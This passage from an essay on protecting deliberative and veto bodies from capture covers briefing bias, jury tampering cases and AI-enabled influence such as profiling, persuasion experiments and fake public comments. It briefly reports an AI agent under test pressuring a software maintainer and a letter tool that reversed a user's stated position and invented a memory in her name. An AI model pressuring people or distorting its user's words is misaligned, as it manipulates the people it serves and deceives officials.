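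One safeguard did work when some participants and academic observers complained that an early facilitator was too controlling and not neutral enough. The organisers heard from everyone involved and then replaced him. Junius takes this as evidence that separate bodies can keep one another in check. The outcome is encouraging, but this facilitator's behaviour was obvious to the people in the room. An assembly member warned that subtle manipulation would be very hard to spot, and most of the participants had never considered that a facilitator might be corrupt. The secretariat also organised the meeting that led to the replacement, so the episode provides little evidence of what would happen if the secretariat were the problem.

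The people who commission an assembly can influence its briefing before any expert arrives. *Deliberative Integrity* (Parry and Curato, 2024) draws on interviews with 62 people who had commissioned, designed, run, evaluated, advised or promoted such assemblies, and it lists control by the commissioning authority as one of five main risks. Some authorities set narrow questions and restrict which experts and information the members get (Curato, *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*). The organisations that run assemblies need the next contract, and some felt they had to accept projects with too little time or a predetermined outcome. These practitioners' reports do not show how common the problem is.

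An outside interest could therefore influence the briefing by persuading the commissioning authority to narrow the question in an ordinary contract. It would not need to contact any member, expert or facilitator.

Keeping the work inside government creates a different problem. In Ireland, the prime minister appoints the chair and the secretary of each citizens' assembly. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) reports concerns that chairs shape the outcome through their choice of experts. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with a guideline from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that the coordinating team should be at arm's length from the authority that commissions the assembly. Irish civil servants reply that the public already trusts them to run other important institutions. That is a reasonable defence of an assembly that advises the government. It would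 be much weaker for a body with a veto over the government's own proposals, because the government would be choosing who briefs the people judging those proposals.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

None of these studies measures how much a briefing changes decisions. The best evidence on that comes from American federal judges, who have life tenure and long experience of weighing arguments. From 1976 until the late 1990s, almost half of all federal judges attended an intensive two-week economics course in a programme founded by the law professor Henry Manne. Corporations and conservative foundations helped pay for the programme, and its lecturers included the Nobel laureates Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson.

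In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Ash, Chen and Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the course with those of judges who had not attended. They used published opinions from the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts. After the course, judges used more economic language, reached more conservative decisions in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. Courts largely assign cases at random, so a change in the kind of cases judges heard is unlikely to explain these results.

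Judges chose whether and when to attend, so some may have signed up because their views were already changing. Comparing each judge's earlier and later decisions reduces this problem but does not remove it. No donor bought a particular ruling, and the study does not show that the decisions got worse, since the judges may have learned something true and useful.

Even so, a company that often fought regulators in court would have welcomed these results, and paying for the course was legal. Secure jobs did not protect the judges from this influence. Hearing lawyers argue both sides of each case did not protect them either, because the course changed how they understood the arguments. A designer should therefore control who trains the members as carefully as who gives them evidence.

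### Balanced witnesses, and witnesses the members choose

Organisers of citizens' assemblies commonly try to prevent a slanted briefing by inviting experts from each side. This requires someone to decide what the sides are. If 19 out of 20 specialists think a dam is safe, a panel with one specialist who agrees and one who disagrees makes expert opinion look evenly divided. If the organiser invites only people who disagree about how high the dam should be, nobody may ask whether the region needs a dam at all.

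Junius notes that a balanced panel may offset the experts' own political leanings but does not stop an interest from influencing them with favours, bribes or threats. No one has yet documented this in a citizens' assembly, although it has happened in other institutions.

The sponsor's best choice of expert can be someone who would be easy to present as a moderate. In an extension of their model, Alonso and Câmara let the sponsor choose an endorser who learns the facts privately and then advises the voters, who know which way the endorser leans. If the sponsor can choose anyone, it can do as well as with the best possible test by picking someone who favours the proposal less than the sponsor does but more than the voters do.

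Letting members call their own witnesses reduces the organiser's control, and Parry and Curato's report recommends giving participants some influence over the choice of experts. But members who are new to a subject may not know whom to call or which questions nobody has answered. Ostbelgien's Council can choose the experts, but it accepts the secretariat's list every time.

Members would be more likely to use this right if they had a budget, a researcher who answered only to them, and enough time between hearings to follow up on what they heard. The organisers could also publish the names of the experts they rejected and draw the final witnesses by lot from a longer list. A lottery would make it harder to handpick a friendly witness, but would help little if most qualified witnesses worked for the same industry.

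### A separate body to set the question

The wording of the question can influence the answer before anyone gives evidence. A board that must decide whether a pesticide is "safe when used as directed" will not hear much about farmers who ignore the directions. The designer can have a separate group write the question, as Ostbelgien does with its Council. The sponsor then cannot write the question alone, and the two-thirds rule makes it harder for a small faction to control the wording.

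The separate group needs protection too, since it usually attracts less attention than the members do. Ostbelgien's experience also suggests that part-time members tend to hand the work back to the permanent staff. Council members told Junius that they often followed the secretariat when setting the agenda.

The group could also decide in advance which tests a sponsor must provide. This would address the prosecutor who orders phone records but no DNA test. Members could threaten to refuse any proposal that arrived without full evidence, but Alonso and Câmara explain why this threat is weak. Once the sponsor has supplied good but incomplete evidence, a majority may prefer to approve the proposal, so the sponsor can expect them to back down. An official could prevent this by returning incomplete files before they reached a vote. Someone would still have to know, before the case begins, which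 tests will matter.

### When opposing advocates reveal the truth

The prosecutor had an advantage partly because nobody else could order a test. Suppose the defence can order tests too, and must also report the results honestly. Sixty defendants were near the scene, 30 of them guilty, and the judge is about to convict all 60.

The defence orders a test that proves one of them guilty. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, which is less than half, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor then orders a test that proves one of the 59 innocent. Now 29 of the remaining 58 are guilty, which is exactly half, so the judge convicts all 58. As long as any group contains both guilty and innocent people, the side losing that group can gain by ordering another test. The contest ends only when the judge knows exactly who is guilty, and she then convicts 30 people and acquits 70.

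The advocates' rivalry reveals the whole truth even though neither wants it to come out. For this to happen, both must have access to every useful test, enough money to pay for it and enough time to answer each other. They must also want opposite verdicts in every case.

If the defence cannot pay for a test, the judge convicts 60 people, as before. If time runs out after the defence's first test, she convicts one person. If it runs out after the prosecutor's reply, she convicts 59, of whom 29 are innocent. The side that orders the last test has a large advantage, so a designer should choose that side deliberately. When approval would be irreversible, there is a case for giving the final turn to the side that opposes it.

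Competition can also fail when only one side holds an important fact. Members can sometimes draw conclusions from that side's silence. If a merging firm says nothing about its future prices, they may infer that it plans to raise them, since a firm that planned to cut them would have said so. But this works only when members know that the firm has information it isn't sharing, so they can't infer anything from its silence about a study they have never heard of.

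Rivals may also share an interest in keeping something quiet. Two construction companies competing for a bridge contract will expose the faults in each other's designs, but neither will mention that the town could manage with a ferry. A body that had to judge humanity's moral conclusions would face a harder version of this problem. The advocates before it might disagree about which conclusion to adopt but share an assumption that everyone had absorbed during the same years of reflection, so none of them would think to challenge it.

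Little is known about how rival sponsors would behave if each could brief members selectively. Caillaud and Tirole leave the question open but note that an opponent could start persuasion cascades of its own. Two sponsors might each win over a different respected member, and the other members could then split between following one or the other without reading either sponsor's report.

The most practical improvement is to fund the weaker side. In the merger example, a public advocate could commission the studies that no household would pay for, with a budget tied to what the firms spend. But the firms will care a great deal about who is appointed. An advocate who argues the households' case sincerely but badly would serve the firms better than one who openly takes their side, because the members would believe they had heard both sides.

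## Protecting members from bribes, threats and private contact

An outside interest that cannot win its case at a hearing can still approach a member at home. Juries offer the best evidence on how to prevent this, because courts keep records and prosecutors publish what they find. Courts guard against such contact in several ways, from screening jurors before the trial to holding the trial without a jury. In June 2024, a court in Minnesota had to use most of these measures within a week.

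### Cash at a juror's home

In April 2024, seven people went on trial in Minneapolis for stealing more than $40 million from a federal programme that fed children during the pandemic, part of a wider fraud case centred on the charity Feeding Our Future. On 2 June, partway through closing arguments, a woman left $120,000 in cash with a relative of one juror and promised more if the juror voted to acquit. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, confirms the offer in *First Defendant Sentenced for Scheme to Bribe Feeding Our Future Juror*. The juror, whom the court called Juror 52, phoned the police as soon as she came home and found the money.

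The judge, Nancy Brasel, dismissed her the next day and replaced her with an alternate. Brasel then questioned the other jurors one at a time. In MPR News' *Feeding Our Future juror describes deliberations, bribery shock* (2026), one of them recalls her asking whether anyone had contacted him over the weekend. Nobody told him why until after the verdict. A second juror had to leave that Tuesday because she had heard about the bribe. The jury convicted five defendants that Friday and acquitted two.

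One of the two, Said Farah, had helped collect the bribe money. The juror who spoke to MPR News said the jury had found Farah's conduct suspicious, but prosecutors had not fully proved any charge. Farah would have gone free if he had stayed out of the bribery plot.

Five people pleaded guilty to the bribery and were sentenced in 2026. The table lists their prison terms as reported in MPR News' *Final defendant sentenced in Feeding Our Future jury bribery plot* (2026). Federal announcements confirm the 57-month term and the ten-year term, the latter in the IRS's *Man sentenced to 120 months’ imprisonment for role in bribing a juror* (2026).

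| | Fraud trial | Sentence for the bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Abdiaziz Farah, lead defendant | 28 years (sentenced in 2025) | 10 years, to follow the first term |
| Abdimajid Nur | 10 years | 5 years, to follow the first term |
| Said Farah | Acquitted | 6½ years |
| Abdulkarim Farah, a younger brother | Not on trial | 57 months |
| Ladan Ali, who delivered the cash | Not on trial | 4 years |

Ali, the plotters' courier, falsely told them that Juror 52 had asked for $500,000. Ali had never spoken to the juror. The plotters raised $200,000, and Ali kept $80,000 of it.

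The people trying to bribe Juror 52 also wanted her to persuade the other jurors. A federal jury must be unanimous, so a single holdout could prevent a conviction but could not produce an acquittal. FOX 9's *Feeding Our Future fraud* reproduces a list of arguments, recovered from Nur's phone, that she was meant to use on her colleagues. An honest juror might have raised some of them, such as the investigators' failure to visit the sites where the defendants claimed to have served meals. If she had taken the money and repeated those arguments, the other jurors could not easily have told that she had been bribed.

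Although the plotters made no explicit threat, Brasel described the juror as "terrified", according to ASIS International's *Federal Fraud Trial Marred by Attempted Bribe of Juror*. Leaving money at a juror's home shows her that the plotters know where she lives. A designer should therefore offer members protection after a bribe as well as a threat.

### Screening and instructions

Before an American trial, the judge and lawyers question prospective jurors and remove those with ties to the parties or fixed opinions about the case. This screening can reveal an existing conflict of interest. It took four days in the first Feeding Our Future trial.

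It also produces the information someone would need to find a juror. The defendants knew the jurors' names, although the public did not. Brasel reasoned that, apart from the lawyers, only the seven defendants had the information needed to reach Juror 52, and she ordered all seven detained. Prosecutors later charged three of them with the bribery. They never charged the other four with it, though those four also spent the end of their trial in custody.

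For the second trial, in 2025, Brasel let defendants read paper copies of the jurors' questionnaires and take notes, but they had to give the notes to their lawyers before leaving the courthouse (MPR News, 2025). Defendants need to know something about the jurors to object to a biased one. The sponsor of a merger or a new airport has a weaker claim to help choose the people who judge its proposal, so a veto body could have an independent official screen members and keep their names from the sponsor.

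Once jurors are seated, the judge tells them not to discuss the case and what to do if someone approaches them. Brasel told the second jury to contact staff immediately, according to Star Tribune's *Jury seated in Feeding Our Future trial*. Giving this instruction takes almost no effort, and it means a member doesn't have to decide alone whether an odd remark was serious enough to mention.

### Reporting an approach

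During a tax-evasion trial in the early 1950s, someone told a juror that he could profit from a verdict in the defendant's favour. The juror told the judge, who told the prosecutors but not the defence. After an FBI investigation, the judge and prosecutors apparently decided that the remark had been a joke. The juror later became foreman, and the jury convicted the defendant, who learned about the incident from a newspaper.

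In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must presume that any private contact with a juror about the case during the trial was harmful, unless it followed the court's rules and the parties knew about it. The burden of proving that the contact was harmless "rests heavily" on the government, and the defence must be able to take part in the hearing.

Both the remark and the FBI's investigation worried the justices. They thought that an FBI agent who questions a juror during a trial is likely to influence him. In its second ruling in the case, in 1956, the Court added that the juror had spent the rest of the trial without learning what the FBI had concluded. He might have wondered whether he was a suspect, and whether an acquittal would look like proof that he had taken money. The Court ordered a new trial. Whoever investigates a member's report therefore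 needs to tell her whether she is under suspicion.

A defendant can rely on the presumption even when someone else was responsible for the contact. Judge Butzner, writing for a federal appeals court, applied it to a man whose co-defendant had tried to bribe a juror at their joint trial. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how strong the presumption is.

The *Remmer* rule helps defendants convicted by a jury but does much less about bribed acquittals, because American prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal. A veto body's rules should presume harm whether the person who approached the member wanted the proposal approved or refused.

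### Alternates, and who should pay for the contact

A court can remove a juror without restarting the trial if it has an alternate, who hears all the evidence but votes only if a juror leaves. Without an alternate, Brasel might have had to abandon a trial that had already lasted six weeks. The drawback is that several people spend weeks at the trial and may never vote.

Automatic replacement could also let an interested party remove a member it expects to vote against it, by arranging a clumsy bribe offer and waiting for her to report it. Juror 52 lost her vote even though she acted properly in reporting the bribe attempt.

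In formal proceedings at American regulatory agencies, an official who receives a private message about the case must put it on the public record. The official can stay on the case, and the agency can require the party responsible for the message to show why it should not lose as a result. This works well when a company's lawyer telephones a commissioner, but less well when a stranger leaves cash, because a rival might have sent the stranger to get the company into trouble. A veto body could let a judge who has no other role in the case decide whether a member who has been contacted can continue and whether anyone should be penalised.

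MPR News' *After fraud acquittal, Feeding Our Future defendant gets 6 1/2 year sentence* (2026) reports that the sentencing judge, Eric Tostrud, called Juror 52 a hero for turning down what could have been "life-changing money". A designer may prefer a safeguard that doesn't depend on such unusual integrity. If the body paid members a reward equal to any bribe they reported, they could collect the same sum legally. But some members might then invite or invent offers, so the body would have to require proof.

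### Keeping names secret

A fully anonymous jury hides jurors' names from the lawyers as well as the public. A former chief judge in Minnesota's largest county told the Star Tribune that American courts rarely use one (*Feeding Our Future attempted bribery case could affect other trials in Minnesota*).

The first anonymous jury in a federal trial sat in 1977, in the case of the New York heroin dealer Leroy Barnes. Federal appeals courts now generally allow anonymous juries only if there is strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection and the trial judge takes reasonable steps to limit the harm to the defence. They consider whether the defendant belongs to a group that could hurt jurors, whether anyone has interfered with the courts before, how long a sentence the defendant faces and how much publicity the case has attracted.

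Anonymity may prejudice jurors, who could conclude that the court is hiding their names because the defendant is dangerous. Judges often give them a milder explanation, such as keeping reporters away. Anonymity also makes it harder for the lawyers to check whether a juror has lied about a connection to the case.

For a veto body, the larger drawback of keeping members' identities secret is the loss of openness. If nobody outside knows who the members are, no reporter can discover that a member's brother is paid by the sponsor. An official with the full list can make such checks, but the public has to trust that official, and anyone who wants to bribe or threaten members has a reason to steal the list.

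Secrecy does not protect a member from someone who already knows them. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Jury Tampering Charges* (Florida Attorney General's Office, May 2026) describes an attempt to bribe a juror in a drug-trafficking trial in Tallahassee. Investigators say that a friend of the defendants discovered that his girlfriend had known one of the jurors since childhood, and that the couple offered the juror $10,000. The juror refused and reported them, an alternate replaced her, and the trial ended in November 2025 with both defendants convicted. The charges against the couple are still pending.

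### Seclusion

A court can also cut jurors off from outside contact, which American courts call sequestration. Fully sequestered jurors live in a hotel and deal only with court and security staff until they reach a verdict. They may also lose their phones and access to the news. Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news outlet, reported that Brasel sequestered the jurors "reluctantly" and apologised to them for the burden. She ordered it only for the deliberations, too late to prevent the delivery to Juror 52's home.

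Judges rarely seclude a jury for a whole trial, partly because it is hard on the jurors. In 1995, the jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent almost nine months in seclusion. Some jurors once refused to come to court after the judge replaced three of their guards. The trial began with 12 jurors and 12 alternates. The court dismissed ten of them, for reasons such as undisclosed personal histories, which left two alternates at the end.

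Seclusion also gives the guards more influence. In 1966, the Supreme Court overturned an Oregon murder conviction because a bailiff guarding a secluded jury had told a juror that the defendant was wicked and guilty. The body should rotate its guards, forbid them to discuss the case, and give members someone other than the guards to report violations to.

### Deciding without a jury

England has tried to limit the damage from jury tampering by allowing majority verdicts. Since 1967, agreement among ten of twelve jurors has been enough for a verdict in most circumstances, partly because Parliament feared that criminals were bribing or frightening single jurors.

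The *Criminal Justice Act 2003* went further and allowed some trials without a jury. Its explanatory notes define "jury tampering" broadly, to include cases in which a jury's independence is, may be or may only appear to be compromised. According to a 2010 Court of Appeal judgment on BAILII, section 44 requires prosecutors to satisfy the judge that there is evidence of a "real and present danger" of tampering, and that even after reasonable protective steps, the likelihood of tampering is so substantial that the interests of justice require a trial without a jury. Tampering in an earlier trial of the same defendant can count as evidence of the danger.

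The first trial under section 44 began in January 2010, with four men accused of an armed robbery at a warehouse near Heathrow airport. Howells (2010), in *First criminal trial without a jury for 400 years to go ahead*, reports that three earlier trials had collapsed amid accusations of jury tampering, at a cost of £22 million. The judge, sitting without a jury, convicted all four men. In *Twelve good men true*, written after the Court of Appeal allowed that trial, the barristers Wolchover and Heaton-Armstrong proposed cheaper ways to protect juries.

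Section 46 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* deals with jury tampering that comes to light during a trial. A judge who is thinking of discharging the jury must first tell both sides why and hear their response. After discharging the jury, the judge can continue alone if that would be fair to the defendant. The law firm Kingsley Napley treats this condition as the central one in *Judge only crown court trials a rarely required safeguard*. Defendants can appeal against the order to continue without a jury, and it has no effect until the appeal court decides. The order was on hold for this reason in a case that reached the appeal court in 2024, published by the National Archives.

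A judge sitting alone has a secure job and, unlike a jury, must give reasons. But the defendant loses the judgement of twelve ordinary people who have no connection with the court. A veto body that fell back on a single official after tampering would lose the same kind of independent judgement, and anyone who expected the official to be friendlier would have a motive to tamper with the members. A new panel under tighter protection is a safer fallback.

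### What the reported cases reveal

In Minnesota and Tallahassee, the protections worked almost as intended, but prosecutors learned of both attempts because an honest juror reported each one. If a juror had taken the money and kept quiet, there might have been no case to study. These trials show that a court can recover from an attempt it knows about, but they provide very little evidence of how often tampering succeeds.

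Jimmy Hoffa's jury tampering came to light partly through an informant. In 1962, Hoffa stood trial in Nashville over payments from a trucking company. A prospective juror reported an offer of $10,000. Much of the evidence about other attempts to influence jurors came from Edward Partin, a union official who spent time with Hoffa during the trial and secretly reported to the government. The judge removed jurors whom he believed Hoffa's associates had tried to influence, but the rest still could not agree on a verdict. In 1964, another jury convicted Hoffa of jury tampering, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison. It is hard to say whether tampering caused the deadlock, since the remaining jurors may simply have disagreed.

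Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how common tampering is. In the IRS's *Fifth juror bribery defendant pleads guilty* (2025), the acting US attorney calls the Minnesota plot an "unprecedented attack" on the justice system, which is hard to reconcile with Hoffa's conviction for jury tampering 60 years earlier. Wolchover and Heaton-Armstrong write that tampering had "supposedly" increased before Parliament passed the 2003 Act. A survey could ask former jurors whether anyone had approached them, but those who took bribes would have the most reason to lie.

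The number of reported attempts means little without the reporting rate. Ten reports imply about one unreported attempt if 90% of approached jurors report it, but 40 if only 20% do. The true rate could be low even if most people are honest, because a careful briber looks for someone who seems unlikely to report. Prosecutors say that the Minnesota plotters picked Juror 52 because she was the youngest juror, at 23, and appeared to be the only person of colour. She reported the attempt, but a briber who chose better might never appear in the records.

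Long sentences may also deter bribery least among the defendants with the most to gain from it. Abdiaziz Farah received 28 years for the fraud and ten more for the bribery. A defendant in his position would serve less time on average if a bribe raised his chance of acquittal by more than 36 percentage points, even if he were certain to be caught. If the risk of being caught were 50%, an increase of 18 points would be enough. A company facing a fine that it can afford would make a similar calculation.

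### Members who go home

A veto body that sits for months can't keep its members in a hotel, so they will see their families, use their phones and perhaps go to work. If there is a 1% chance each week that someone privately approaches a member, the chance of at least one approach is about 6% over six weeks and 41% over a year.

Such a body also needs more alternates. Suppose that 12 members and two alternates each have a 5% chance of having to leave for any reason. The body then has a 97% chance of finishing with 12 people. If service lasts long enough to raise each person's chance of leaving to 20%, the body needs seven alternates to have about the same chance of finishing with 12. The Simpson court lost ten of its 24 jurors and alternates.

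Members may also lose their anonymity by accident. In April 2024, a juror in Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York told the judge that friends, relatives and colleagues had recognised her from details in news reports, even though the court had withheld her name. She no longer felt sure she could be fair, and the judge excused her. A body that wants to show its members are a cross-section of the public should publish totals for the whole group instead of a profile of each member, especially now that AI tools can help match such details to a name.

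Exposure can also come after the decision. A grand jury holds a veto because it can block a prosecution. In August 2023, one in Georgia indicted Trump and 18 others, and the indictment listed the grand jurors' names, as is usual in that state. Within days, people posted what they claimed were the jurors' addresses and photographs, and some made threats. The threats could not change the indictment, but they could influence the next grand jury, whose members would know what might happen to them if they made an unpopular decision.

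Protection therefore has to last longer than the members' service. The body could keep their names confidential for years, help them remove personal details from the internet and give them a police contact who already knows about the case. Members should remain free to speak. The juror who described the Minnesota trial did so almost two years later, after MPR News checked his identity and agreed not to print his name.

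During the months when members are living their ordinary lives, a ban on all outside conversation would be hard to obey and almost impossible to enforce. A more practical rule would let members talk to anyone about other things but require them to report any contact about the case within a day, including contact through a relative. If the body draws its final voters by lot at the end, it can limit seclusion to those 12 people and the last few days.

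The duty to report should also cover job offers and gifts for some years after the vote. Some honest members will lose an opportunity as a result, because even an employer with nothing to hide may prefer a candidate whose appointment doesn't have to go through an ethics office.

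## What AI gives an outside interest, and whether the body should have AI help

A duty to report private contact does not cover influence that reaches members through ordinary channels. A quarry company can file an expert report or get thousands of residents to write in without making an improper approach to any member. Companies did both long before AI, but they had to pay people to do the work. AI lowers the cost of learning about the members, tailoring an argument to each one, producing expert submissions and simulating public opinion.

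### Learning about members and arguing with each one

Language models are good at inferring personal details from what people write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2024) tested several models on the comments of 520 Reddit users, asking for details such as age, income and home town. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. An outside interest could profile a whole panel in an afternoon. But a member's age and home town do not reveal what would change her vote, and so far only argument supports the claim that such a profile would help capture her.

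Experiments differ on how much tailoring an argument to its audience helps AI persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which tailoring added less than one percentage point to a model's persuasive effect.

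The larger sample is more convincing, and it suggests that an outside interest would gain little by rewording its case for each member. A profile may be more useful for deciding whom to approach, for example by helping to find the respected but doubtful member who can start one of Caillaud and Tirole's persuasion cascades. AI agents might also make the approach themselves. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent being tested had pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

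### Expert submissions

AI-written expert material has already reached courts and governments. In 2024, a Stanford professor used AI to help draft an expert statement defending a Minnesota law on deepfakes, and the statement cited articles that did not exist. The judge refused to consider it. A year later, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained invented references. Neither the professor nor Deloitte seems to have meant to deceive anyone, and both cases were discovered because the sources were fake. A careful sponsor would check its references, so its AI-written reports might never be noticed.

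AI lets a sponsor produce a 40,000-page file for very little money, which makes information capture cheaper. People still disagree about whether AI helps sponsors more than their opponents. A household that would not give up a day to fight a merger might spend ten minutes asking an AI system to draft a submission. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, notes that generative AI has helped individuals draft comments and take part in government.

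### Letters from the public

Faked public opinion is the best documented of these dangers, and it predates today's AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them. One college student who opposed the repeal had filed another 7.7 million.

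Crude fake comments repeat the same wording, which language models can avoid. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a health-insurance proposal in Idaho and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal, and the people he tested could not tell them from real ones.

Kreps and Kriner (2023) ran a similar experiment on American state legislators, emailing about 7,000 of them letters written by either students or GPT-3. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters. The experiment measured only replies, so it does not show whether the letters would have changed any votes.

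Other tools get real people to send the letters. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, a documentary researcher describes a website that offered in August 2026 to help her write to California's attorney general about a film-studio merger. She typed that she wanted him to block it. The site drafted a letter in her name that included a made-up memory of unemployment and urged him to drop his opposition. The founder of the company behind the tool calls such letters "AI-assisted", and users can review them before sending. But if a user had sent that letter without reading it carefully, an official who checked whether the sender existed would have found nothing wrong.

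### The Southern California air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to move homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee on each gas appliance, from $50 for a water heater within the target to $500 for a furnace above it. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

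The district's board has 13 members, a mix of local elected officials and state appointees, as Harvey reported for California Black Media. On 6 June 2025, it rejected the rules 7–5. It then voted 7–4 to consider weaker options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an item on its agenda usually attracts fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the gas utility that helped lead the opposition.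 He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

District staff had noticed some odd messages, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages in different people's names came from a single address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about the messages sent in their names.

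Five replies are too few to support an estimate. Even if those five people were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not random, because someone whose name had been misused had more reason to reply.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says AI did not write the letters in this campaign, although his company offers that service to other clients. He says the messages came from outreach to more than half a million people in the company's database. He declined to explain how the company had contacted them or produced the comments, citing confidentiality. He also suggested that the three people might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed.

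The Los Angeles Times quoted agency insiders who thought the emails had "almost certainly" influenced the board. Klink, a consultant who sells campaigns, claimed in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he has an obvious reason to take credit. The district's spokeswoman could not say whether the campaign had affected the vote.

The members gave other reasons. Janet Nguyen said that the rules would penalise people by making household appliances more expensive. V. Manuel Perez objected to the burden on homeowners and small businesses. He also worried about the electrical grid and noted that no city council in his area supported the rules, according to his office's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). These statements do not settle whether Klink's campaign persuaded the members, because the campaign had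 also stressed cost, and members may not know which message persuaded them.

The emails were only part of the pressure on the board. SoCalGas and its allies had persuaded officials in dozens of cities to object. A candidate for governor asked the board to reject the rules two days before the vote, and the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if it passed them. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's original story, reports that a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the rules' opponents were worried about cost. The reprint's headline goes beyond the evidence about who wrote the comments and what effect they had.

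If one of the seven opponents had voted yes, the board would have split six to six, and a tied motion normally fails. The emails therefore decided the outcome only if they changed at least two votes. That is possible, but some members seem to have disliked the fees more than the goal. Patricia Lock Dawson said at the meeting that she wanted "more carrot than stick". *South Coast AQMD Boosts Funding for Heat Pump Rebate Program* (2026) reports that the board later approved another $60 million for rebates on electric replacements, in October 2026.

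In March 2026, the newspaper's findings led 22 state and local officials to ask California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the rules. Prosecutors had not opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote that month.

### A smaller campaign and a new law

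A similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area involved far fewer letters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent the local air district at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. The letters asked for more economic analysis of a rule on gas water heaters, and the district's staff later recommended a one-year delay. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not written the letters in their names. The council denies that AI was involved.

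Chevron, a member of the group, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Neither has explained what the money was for. It is also unclear whether the letters caused the delay. If they did, an outside interest may not need 20,000 messages, and 85 are much less likely to arouse suspicion.

California's governor signed a law in September 2026 in response to these cases. It prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI to help with their own comments if they do not send an unusual number. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

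The prohibition covers only false letters that involve AI. If CiviClick's account is right, this part of the law would not have applied to its campaign, even if some senders never consented. It would probably not cover the letter about the film studios either, because a real person would have chosen to send it.

A simpler defence is for a veto body to stop counting letters. Members who need to know what the public thinks can commission a survey of randomly chosen residents. They can still read letters for facts and arguments, which do not become stronger when 20,000 people repeat them.

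### What the persuasion experiments found

In a conversation, an outside interest can answer each objection instead of making its case only once, as it would in a letter. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates before elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points.

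The experiments in *Science* tested how well 19 AI models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate, so a body that checks facts may be harder to persuade than the participants, who had no time to look anything up.

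*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who could earn bonuses for persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
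|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

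AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached group disappeared. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

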